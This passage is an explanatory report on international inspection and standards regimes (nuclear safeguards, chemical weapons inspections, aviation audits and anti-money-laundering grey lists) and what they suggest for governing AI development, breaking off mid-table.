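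Iraq's main technique was electromagnetic separation, which needs big magnets and a great deal of electricity. The Americans had used it during the Second World War and then given it up as wasteful. Iraq concealed its programme for about a decade, although it had not yet produced enough material for a weapon. The 1946 consultants had believed that a whole programme would be too large to conceal, but they had assumed that inspectors could search for secret plants. In the 1980s, the Agency's inspectors mostly checked accounts at sites that governments had declared.

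States responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that requires a government to declare its uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already inspecting the same site. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and have a laboratory test the cloths for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away. Under the protocol's provisions for managed access, a company may cover equipment or switch off screens as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check.

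The protocol made hidden work riskier, but it binds only the states that agree to it. By the end of 2024 it was in force in 136 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. Most of the rest have little nuclear material. Iran, which has a great deal, applied the protocol for two periods and stopped both times.

### North Korea and the limits of a finding

The Agency can find that a state has broken its agreement, but it can do little in response. Inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The Board can ask the state to remedy the breach. It can also cut off technical assistance and report the matter to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any permanent member can still block them with the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

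North Korea tested this arrangement soon after Iraq did. It signed its safeguards agreement in 1992 and declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one batch. Agency scientists analysed samples from the plant and found signs of several batches over different years, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite pictures showed two places where it might have buried the waste. When the Agency asked to see them in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT.

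The Board reported the breach to the Security Council in April. The Council asked North Korea to cooperate but imposed no penalties. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and Agency inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, left the treaty the following month and tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

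The inspectors did well to catch a false declaration within months, from a few samples, in a country with strong reasons to mislead them. But China opposed sanctions and other governments feared a war in Korea, so the finding had few immediate consequences. Joint ownership would have faced the same problem, because a government that can expel inspectors can also expel foreign managers.

### Iran

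Iran's case has lasted longer, and sustained pressure helped produce a deal that later broke down. In 2002 an exile group revealed an enrichment plant Iran was building at Natanz. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to halt some of its nuclear work and then imposed several rounds of sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on enrichment and closer inspection, and the Council suspended the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the limits.

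On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated with an investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined in. The attack must have taken far longer than a day to prepare, so the timing is not evidence that the finding caused it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran then suspended cooperation and has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, so the Agency has lost track of what those plants had produced.

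The missing material is in the most urgent category under the goals. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In a July 2025 letter, described in a later report (IAEA 2025), the Agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of even one significant quantity within a month. By late November 2026 inspectors had not seen the stock for 17 months.

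Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and the Agency stopped all its field work in Iran, its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board in June (IAEA, 2026). An interim accord between Washington and Tehran that month seemed to offer a way to resume inspections. Grossi said the accord required them, but an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said two days earlier that there were no plans to allow them, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). On 19 November, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station.

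The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. The Agency's statute requires such a report after a finding of non-compliance. Four Western governments said in a joint statement, published as the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that the Board had held back for more than a year to give Iran time. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) noted that sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China can veto them and had both voted against the report.

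Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the mandate of the expert panel that was supposed to monitor the Council's old sanctions, although eleven members voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The sanctions had come back into force in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 deal, but Russia argues that the Council's authority over the matter lapsed in October 2025. The permanent members therefore disagree about whether the sanctions are still in force, and nobody is checking on the Council's behalf whether countries apply them.

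Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and has insisted that the Agency keep what it learns confidential. The Agency says it is ready to return at short notice, and the Western governments say there is no technical obstacle. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its stock hidden, but its complaint has some basis, because a declaration that tells inspectors where the sensitive plants are would also be useful to an air force. Iran told the Agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the 2025 strikes. The inspectors' first visit was due on the day the bombing started, and the Agency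 still does not know exactly where the plant is.

Waiting has worked in at least one other Middle Eastern country. In September 2026 the Board dropped Syria's non-compliance from its agenda after 15 years, according to *Syria says IAEA decision closes 15-year safeguards file* (Fares, 2026), a report from the Syrian state news agency. However, Syria's government had changed by then, and an inspectorate cannot bring about such a change.

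In Iraq, the inspectors lacked the right to look beyond the declared material. In North Korea and Iran, they discovered that something was wrong, but other states then failed to agree on a response or made the inspectors' job impossible. Measurement error at a reprocessing plant did not decide any of these three big cases. Miller's problem is still real, but a government that wants a bomb has so far found it easier to build a secret plant or keep inspectors out than to secretly divert plutonium from a monitored plant.

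### States that inspect themselves

The NPT does not require safeguards in the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Each has signed a "voluntary offer", under which it lists some civilian plants and the Agency chooses which of them to inspect. The offers were partly meant to reassure countries such as Germany and Japan that inspections would not put only their industries at a disadvantage. The state can withdraw plants and material from the arrangement. In its yearly conclusion on the five, quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, the Agency therefore reports only on material in "selected facilities", and concludes that it stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it as the agreement allows. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular plants and material.

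Safeguards have therefore never limited what the leading nuclear powers built for their own arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles through separate treaties with each other, which they verified mainly with their own satellites and, later, their own inspectors.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

Many proposals for AI, including most plans for an "IAEA for AI", take this system as their model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and collects the usual objections to the comparison. AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

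Private ownership is the weakest of these objections, at least where a government is willing to enforce the rules. Rokkasho belongs to a company, and inspectors have worked in commercial plants for decades. The objection about detection is much stronger. Nuclear accounting works, to the extent it does, because material is conserved, so plutonium that leaves one tank must be somewhere else. AI chips are conserved too, and they are easier to count than plutonium in acid because they are separate items. But the computing done on them leaves no comparable residue, and a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an auditor would find nothing missing.

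The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics and has changed little in eighty years, while the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling as developers find better methods. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) borrow from nuclear safeguards to propose limits on large training runs, but concede that better methods would soon make any fixed limit out of date. A significant quantity for AI would need frequent revision, and each revision would reopen the bargaining over who has to stop.

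Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the critics expect too much from the comparison. In Hatz's view, a historical case doesn't have to be a template to supply concepts, warn against designs that failed, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. That is true, but almost any well-documented case could do the same. Some of the nuclear experience applies more directly. Inspectors need the right to look for undeclared activity, which the Agency lacked in Iraq. They can protect trade secrets by agreeing in advance on what they need to see. A technical finding is worth making even when nobody acts on it at once, as in North Korea, because other governments can learn from it what they are dealing with.

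The political conditions are harder to reproduce. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, argue that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They see no such shared understanding about AI yet. The treaty also requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. An AI treaty that copied this rule would exempt the United States and China, which build most of the leading AI models.

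## Chemical weapons inspections in private factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all 193 members from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. The same ban applies to the United States and Russia, which held most of the world's stocks, as to every other member. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). By July 2023 they had destroyed all of it under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague.

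The OPCW also inspects factories, most of them private, to check that nobody makes new weapons. Some ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas also go into pesticides, plastics and ink, and an ordinary chemical plant may have the equipment to make a weapon. The negotiators left these plants with their owners and gave inspectors the right to visit them.

### Which factories the treaty covers

Under the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to kill or harm people with it. This includes even chlorine, which waterworks use to disinfect drinking water. Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules. Governments must declare sites that handle more than a certain amount of a listed chemical in a year, and inspectors may visit the larger ones.

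| Group | Examples | Declare above | Inspect above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g, for research or medical work | Same level |
| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient and the starting point for mustard gas | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale civilian use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
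| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many pesticides and solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The last row is included because a pesticide plant that handles phosphorus compounds might need few changes to its equipment to make a nerve agent.

The schedules are slow to change. Members first amended them in 2020, to add the Novichok nerve agents, two years after someone used one in the English city of Salisbury. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, an unscheduled frog toxin. The OPCW's head replied that using any toxic chemical to kill breaks the treaty. But a laboratory that makes a few grams of an unscheduled poison does not have to declare it and will not be inspected.

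As with nuclear safeguards, national law applies the treaty's duties to companies, and each government must set up a national authority to deal with the OPCW. In Britain this is the energy ministry, DESNZ, which gets its powers from the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. Companies report to the authority, which sends the OPCW a declaration every year. An Australian statute (Australian Government, 2014) makes it an offence to produce a listed chemical without a permit, make false statements or interfere with monitoring equipment. However, 28 years after the treaty took effect, 131 members had comprehensive laws, while 62 had partial laws or none (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2025).

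The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at plants making unlisted chemicals. The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although the Director-General warned that travel costs and insecurity might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme. In recent years members have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to inspection, so inspectors reach about one in 25 each year.

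Schedule 2 sites get more than their share of inspections because the OPCW chooses them by risk. It picks Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical plants partly at random, and the treaty limits inspections of these plants in any one country to three plus 5% of the declared sites, up to 20 a year. A country reaches that maximum at 340 sites. China has far more, but the sites above 340 don't increase the number of inspections it can receive.

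### A routine inspection

Suppose a company uses 20 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. The OPCW notifies the national authority at least 48 hours before a team reaches the plant. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals, the notice is 120 hours. Officials meet the inspectors where they enter the country and escort them to the site. The company has up to three hours to explain the layout and safety rules, and the team then draws up an inspection plan.

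The inspectors have up to 96 hours. They tour the production area, compare the equipment with its declared purpose, and go through records of stocks and sales. They check whether the declaration is accurate, whether any thiodiglycol has gone missing, and whether the plant is making a Schedule 1 chemical such as mustard gas. These checks are much looser than nuclear accounting, and the treaty sets no figure for the smallest loss that inspectors should detect. At a plant that makes only Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, inspectors have 24 hours and see records only if the host agrees.

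The team can also ask for samples. Plant staff normally take them while the inspectors watch, and the host may keep duplicates. If they can, the inspectors analyse the samples on site with an instrument that separates a mixture and compares its components with a library of known chemicals. The software can hide everything except matches, so inspectors can learn that a tank contains no mustard gas without learning the recipe for the plant's product. If a sample has to leave the site, at least two approved laboratories analyse it separately. But the OPCW planned and completed only six sampling missions in 2025, so on most visits the evidence comes from documents, equipment and conversations.

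The inspection team reviews its preliminary findings with the company and government officials within 24 hours of finishing. It gives the government a factual report within ten days, and the government can add comments before the report goes to the head of the OPCW. If the report suggests a breach, the member states decide how to respond.

### What a company may cover up

A chemical company's recipes and process designs are worth stealing, and an inspector may come from a competitor's country. The treaty deals with this through managed access. The most detailed rules are the ones for inspections of suspected violations, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. They allow the host to:

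- clear sensitive papers out of offices
- put covers over displays, stock and machinery
- log off computers and switch off instruments that show data
- restrict the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals, or what they break down into, are present
- have inspectors pick some of the buildings at random instead of seeing them all
- admit only individual inspectors to part of the site, in exceptional cases

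The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift a corner of the cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If it withholds information, it must try to address the inspectors' concern another way.

These rights belong to the government, so a company that wants to cover a machine needs its national authority's support. India's National Authority tells the officials who escort inspectors that they must both protect the plant's confidential information and clear up any doubts. These duties can conflict, because an escort who withholds too much will leave the inspectors with more doubts.

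A government can also restrict access to protect national security. The annex forbids it to use this right to hide a violation, but inspectors cannot force their way in. They can report how much access they received and whether it was enough. A refusal therefore becomes part of the evidence, and other governments decide how much weight to give it.

Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. After an inspection of a suspected violation, the details stay in a protected appendix at the OPCW, and the host can ask the OPCW to remove unrelated secrets from the report before other governments see it. A Confidentiality Commission handles disputes between states about leaks. But the treaty exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company whose secrets they leak can't expect compensation from it. Hackers also target the OPCW, which blocked more than 17,000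 suspicious emails and at least one advanced malware campaign in the five months to March 2026.

### How the rules took shape

Governments tried out inspections before they signed the treaty in January 1993. In 1984 the United States had proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, and many diplomats expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When it accepted the principle in 1987, American and British officials had to consider that Soviet inspectors might enter their own weapons laboratories. Britain held practice inspections at sensitive military sites and found that covers and negotiated access could protect most of its secrets. Managed access grew largely out of these exercises.

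From 1988, more than a dozen countries held trial inspections at civilian chemical plants, including one in West Virginia in 1989. Companies opened their sites, and trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators on which records inspectors would need and where trade secrets were at risk. The industry wanted to distance itself from poison gas and preferred rules it had helped to write.

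The chemical industry also had a commercial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Since 2000, the treaty has barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, and they may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only with an official assurance about their use. The American industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. So companies that would have to admit inspectors lobbied for the treaty, and the US Senate approved it five days before it took effect.

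Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its limits on trade with non-members have not persuaded them to join, and at least the first three have military reasons for staying out that probably matter more to them than chemical imports.

The United States still had to reconcile inspections with the Fourth Amendment to its constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The treaty requires the host to allow as much access as it can, taking account of its constitutional duties on property and searches. Under a 1998 law, American officials first ask the company for consent. If it refuses a routine inspection, they ask a judge for an administrative warrant, for which they need to show only that the OPCW selected the site under neutral rules. If it refuses an inspection prompted by another country's accusation, they need a criminal warrant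 based on probable cause. Probable cause could be hard to show if the accusation rests on intelligence that the accuser won't share with an American judge.

Congress restricted inspections more than the constitution required. It let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it banned inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Other countries can cite both exceptions to justify their own. Congress also passed the law late, and inspectors did not enter an American commercial plant until 2000, three years after the treaty took effect.

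### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites, which was also the weakness of nuclear safeguards in Iraq. Any member can therefore demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The host cannot veto the inspection, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

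The host learns which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country. It can then dispute the boundary of the inspection area, but it must let the team inside within 108 hours of its arrival. Until then, the inspectors watch the exits, photograph traffic and check departing vehicles under managed access, although they may not search people or private cars. Four and a half days is enough time to carry out documents or a flask, but it would be much harder to remove a production line and every trace of what it made without being noticed. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours.

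No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. Governments have not given an agreed reason, but several are plausible. The accuser has to reveal some of what it knows. If the accused country removes the evidence before inspectors arrive, their report will seem to clear it. The accused country can also retaliate with a request of its own. And after 29 years without a challenge inspection, the first request would itself be a serious escalation.

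States can also use milder procedures. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan, through the Executive Council, to answer allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. By March 2026 the OPCW had not received a well-substantiated request to do more, and its staff cannot open an investigation on their own. Ukraine has asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying the chemical in samples from the front, but not in finding out who used it. The laboratories confirmed that the samples contained tear gas, which the treaty bans as a method of warfare.

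### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other members destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

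Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts that UN and OPCW investigators repeatedly concluded that government forces had used sarin and chlorine, which Syria and its ally Russia denied. In 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end a joint UN–OPCW investigation into who was responsible. The OPCW's members have no veto, and in 2018 a majority voted to give the organisation its own team to identify the attackers.

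In 2020 the team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did nothing. In April 2021 the members took away its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold any office in the organisation, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. No member had been penalised this way before, according to Newsday. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the suspension largely symbolic, though it sent a political signal. Individual governments responded more harshly, including with American air strikes in 2017 and American, British and French strikes in 2018.

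Inspectors made little progress until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government let them in and handed over tens of thousands of pages of documents. By May 2026 the OPCW had information on more than 100 suspect locations beyond the 26 that Syria had declared, and its teams had visited more than 20 of them. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Cooperation has not always been smooth. When inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, Syrian officials told them someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly scrapped them.

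Syria regained its rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Taha, 2026, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*). In 2021 the members had made this conditional on Syria completing every measure they had demanded. As of May it had completed none, but in November 2025 the members had already allowed the Council to decide on the basis of progress. This was sensible, since the new government needed help more than punishment. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). A first chemical missile was destroyed in November, according to the Syrian state news agency (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

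### Chemical plants and AI companies

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one model for their proposed controls on compute. Its rules on secrecy are probably the most useful part. Under similar rules, an AI company could hide its code and its customers' data while inspectors check something narrow, such as whether a training run was larger than declared. If the company refused one kind of evidence, it would have to offer another. Technical tools might make such checks less intrusive, but chemical companies have accepted inspections for decades with little more than covers, escorts and agreed procedures.

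National laws could place similar duties on AI companies, but so few states host these companies that each state matters a great deal. The chemical treaty remained in force through three years without inspections of American industry, but an AI agreement with the same gap would leave many of the leading developers uninspected.

Sampling is much harder to copy for AI. In August 2025 inspectors took samples from corroded barrels buried in Syrian soil, and a laboratory still found a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. Using an AI model to plan an attack doesn't change the model's weights. The developer's logs may record the conversation, but the developer can delete them, and someone who runs a copy of the model on private machines need not keep any. Inspectors can test whether a model can help with an attack, but that doesn't show whether anyone has used it for one.

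A general-purpose model is more like chlorine than sarin because it has many ordinary uses. Chlorine has so many that the negotiators left it off the schedules. The OPCW does not routinely inspect the plants that make it, but does investigate chlorine attacks after they happen.

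## Aviation safety and money laundering: standards backed by market access

Nuclear and chemical inspectors report to governments, which have often failed to agree on a response. In aviation and banking, a country with poor supervision can lose business even when governments haven't agreed on a response. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for international flights. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Neither owns an airline or a bank or can fine anyone. Their standards matter because other governments and companies use them to decide whose airlines may land and which banks to deal with.

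### ICAO's standards and audits

ICAO has 193 member states under the Chicago Convention of 1944. The members elect a Council of 36 states, which adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. The standards make up most of the convention's 19 annexes, which cover matters such as pilots' licences, maintenance and accident investigation.

A government can opt out of a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to tell ICAO how its own practice differs, so that other members know. For example, ICAO's standards bar anyone aged 65 or over from piloting an international airline flight. A country may let its pilots fly until 67 if it notifies ICAO, but other countries may then keep those pilots out of their airspace.

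Airlines could hardly cross borders without some agreement of this kind. When an Aeroméxico jet lands in Chicago, its certificate of airworthiness and its pilots' licences are Mexican. Article 33 obliges American officials to recognise these documents instead of examining the aircraft and pilots from scratch, as long as Mexico's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. People in Chicago therefore depend on Mexican inspectors, and the American government has good reason to check how competent those inspectors are. If it finds them lacking, it can restrict Mexican airlines' flights, because a scheduled airline needs permission from every country it serves.

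ICAO helps governments judge each other through audits, which it made compulsory in 1999. The auditors examine the national aviation authority and not the airlines. They work through several hundred standard questions, such as whether the authority has enough qualified inspectors and whether it makes airlines correct the faults they find. ICAO then calculates a score called effective implementation:

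satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country with 600 satisfactory answers to 800 applicable questions scores 75%, slightly above the recent world average of about 70%. Every question counts equally, so a missing clause in the aviation law lowers the score as much as a failure to inspect aircraft. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a "significant safety concern", when a country lets an airline keep flying below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk.

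ICAO raised a concern of this kind about Thailand in early 2015. ICAO had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and recertified its international airlines, and ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017.

### American ratings and the European blacklist

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also issued its own ratings of foreign aviation authorities, based on ICAO's standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the ratings concern a country's ability to supervise its airlines, not the quality of any one airline. The assessors look at eight elements of oversight defined by ICAO, including aviation law, technical staff training, surveillance, and the resolution of safety problems.

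The FAA says that when a foreign airline applies for a permit to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks it to evaluate the airline's home regulator. A team with experts in flight operations, maintenance and aviation law typically spends a week in the country, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*. The country is rated Category 1 if its regulator meets the standards on all eight elements, and Category 2 if it fails on any of them. The FAA used to distinguish "conditional" from "unacceptable" oversight but merged the two ratings in 2000, so Category 2 now covers both regulators with one serious gap and those that fail on everything.

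Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer American inspection, but they can't add new ones. American airlines also can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers, a practice known as codesharing. The freeze doesn't strand passengers when it starts, but it becomes more expensive for the restricted airlines over time as their competitors expand.

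Mexico went through the whole process between 2020 and 2023. The FAA assessed its regulator, AFAC, from October 2020 to February 2021 and found that it fell short of ICAO's minimum standards in several areas. On 25 May 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2. Aeroméxico, Volaris and Viva Aerobus kept their American routes but couldn't open new ones or use newly delivered aircraft on existing ones. Delta had to remove its flight numbers from Aeroméxico's flights. American airlines could still add flights to Mexico as travel recovered from the pandemic. Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, said Mexico had met the requirements and that the decision helped American airlines.

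The Mexican government nevertheless did what the FAA wanted. AFAC worked through the findings with technical help from the FAA, and in 2023 Mexico amended its aviation law. The FAA restored Mexico's Category 1 rating on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. Mexico still had that rating in April 2025, according to the FAA's list of ratings, *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

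López Obrador had a point about who gained, since an American agency had limited the growth of American airlines' competitors. But Delta, a large shareholder in Aeroméxico, also lost, and the FAA had applied standards that Mexico accepted as a member of ICAO. The FAA had also downgraded Mexico in 2010 and restored its rating after four months, but whatever improvements Mexico made then did not last.

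The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe. It published its first list of banned airlines in 2006, after several fatal crashes, and the European Commission updates it with advice from national experts and the EU's aviation safety agency. They use ICAO's audits, spot checks of foreign aircraft at European airports, and hearings with the airlines and their regulators. In June 2025 the list contained 169 airlines. The Commission had listed 142 of them because it did not trust the regulators of 17 countries, most of them in Africa.

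An airline can get off the EU's list of banned airlines before others from its country do. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007. Garuda, the national carrier, wanted to fly to Amsterdam again and got off the list in 2009, while the last Indonesian airlines stayed on it until 2018. Removing airlines individually gives the strongest ones a reason to improve and to press their regulator for better supervision.

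### The FATF's evaluations and lists

The G7, a group of large democratic economies, created the FATF in 1989. It now has 38 member countries, although it suspended Russia in February 2023, and nine regional bodies apply its standards to most of the rest of the world (FATF, 2026). Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty. For example, they call on governments to make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and ensure that investigators can find out who really owns a company. Governments put the recommendations into national law, and banks follow that law to keep their licences.

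Officials from other countries carry out the evaluations. They study the country's laws, then visit for two or three weeks to interview police, prosecutors, regulators and banks. They rate compliance with each of the 40 recommendations and separately rate effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminal money. The members then debate and adopt the report.

Countries with serious weaknesses across the evaluation usually get a year to improve. If they do not improve enough, the FATF can place them on one of two public lists. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) is for countries that have promised to correct their deficiencies by agreed deadlines and accept extra monitoring in the meantime. The blacklist is for the countries of greatest concern, and the FATF asks other governments to take protective measures against them. The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*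 (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. The FATF removed four in October and left three countries on the blacklist, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). It asks governments for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for stricter checks on business with Myanmar.

The effect of grey-listing depends on how banks react, because the listing does not formally restrict any transaction. Suppose a bank in Kenya, a grey-listed country, wants to pay a supplier in dollars. It usually needs an account at a larger bank in New York, called a correspondent bank. The New York bank must check its foreign partners, and American regulators can fine it heavily if criminals use the account. Grey-listing makes the checks more expensive and the risk look greater. If the account earns little, the New York bank may close it,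 which bankers call "de-risking".

Some governments turn the lists into legal duties. The European Commission's *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* explains that the Commission must itself identify high-risk countries outside the EU. The Commission mostly follows the FATF, and European banks must examine business with the countries it identifies more closely.

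Monaco, a tiny state with a large banking sector, shows how a country gets onto and off the FATF's grey list. European evaluators published a critical report on Monaco in January 2023, and the FATF grey-listed it in June 2024. Monaco's action plan required it to ask other countries more often to seize criminal assets, give its investigating judges and prosecutors more resources, and impose tougher penalties for money laundering. In June 2025 the European Commission added Monaco to the EU's high-risk list. A year later the FATF gave the reforms a preliminary pass, but assessors still had to confirm them on site (Tanti 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). The FATF removed Monaco from the grey list on 30 October 2026 (Brodie 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

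Other countries have been slower. When the FATF removed Monaco, it warned Vietnam, on the list since 2023, about its lack of progress (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

### How much grey-listing costs

The economic cost of a listing is hard to measure because the FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and weak institutions also deter investors. Banks and investors can also anticipate a listing, so they may withdraw money before it happens.

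The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, by Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 from 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Interest rates, commodity prices, credit ratings and many other factors also affect capital flows. Counting combinations and variations, the economists had 2,842 possible control variables, far too many for an ordinary regression.

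They therefore used a machine-learning method called double-selection lasso. It picks out the variables that help predict capital inflows and then, separately, those that help predict grey-listing. An ordinary regression then estimates the effect of grey-listing on inflows, controlling for every variable picked in either step. The second step keeps variables that matter for listing even if they are only weakly related to inflows, because leaving them out could distort the result.

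Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of quarterly GDP around the time of the listing, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 10.5%. Direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3% to 3.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, the estimate implies a drop in total inflows of about $1.9 billion per quarter.

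They also reviewed earlier work by Kudrle, Farias and de Almeida, Balakina and colleagues, Collin and colleagues, and Morse, and considered the evidence for an effect weak. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a newer study from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a clear effect, but a much smaller one than the IMF economists had found.

| Study | Data | Effect of grey-listing |
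|---|---|---|
| Kudrle | 38 tax havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic effect on bank flows |
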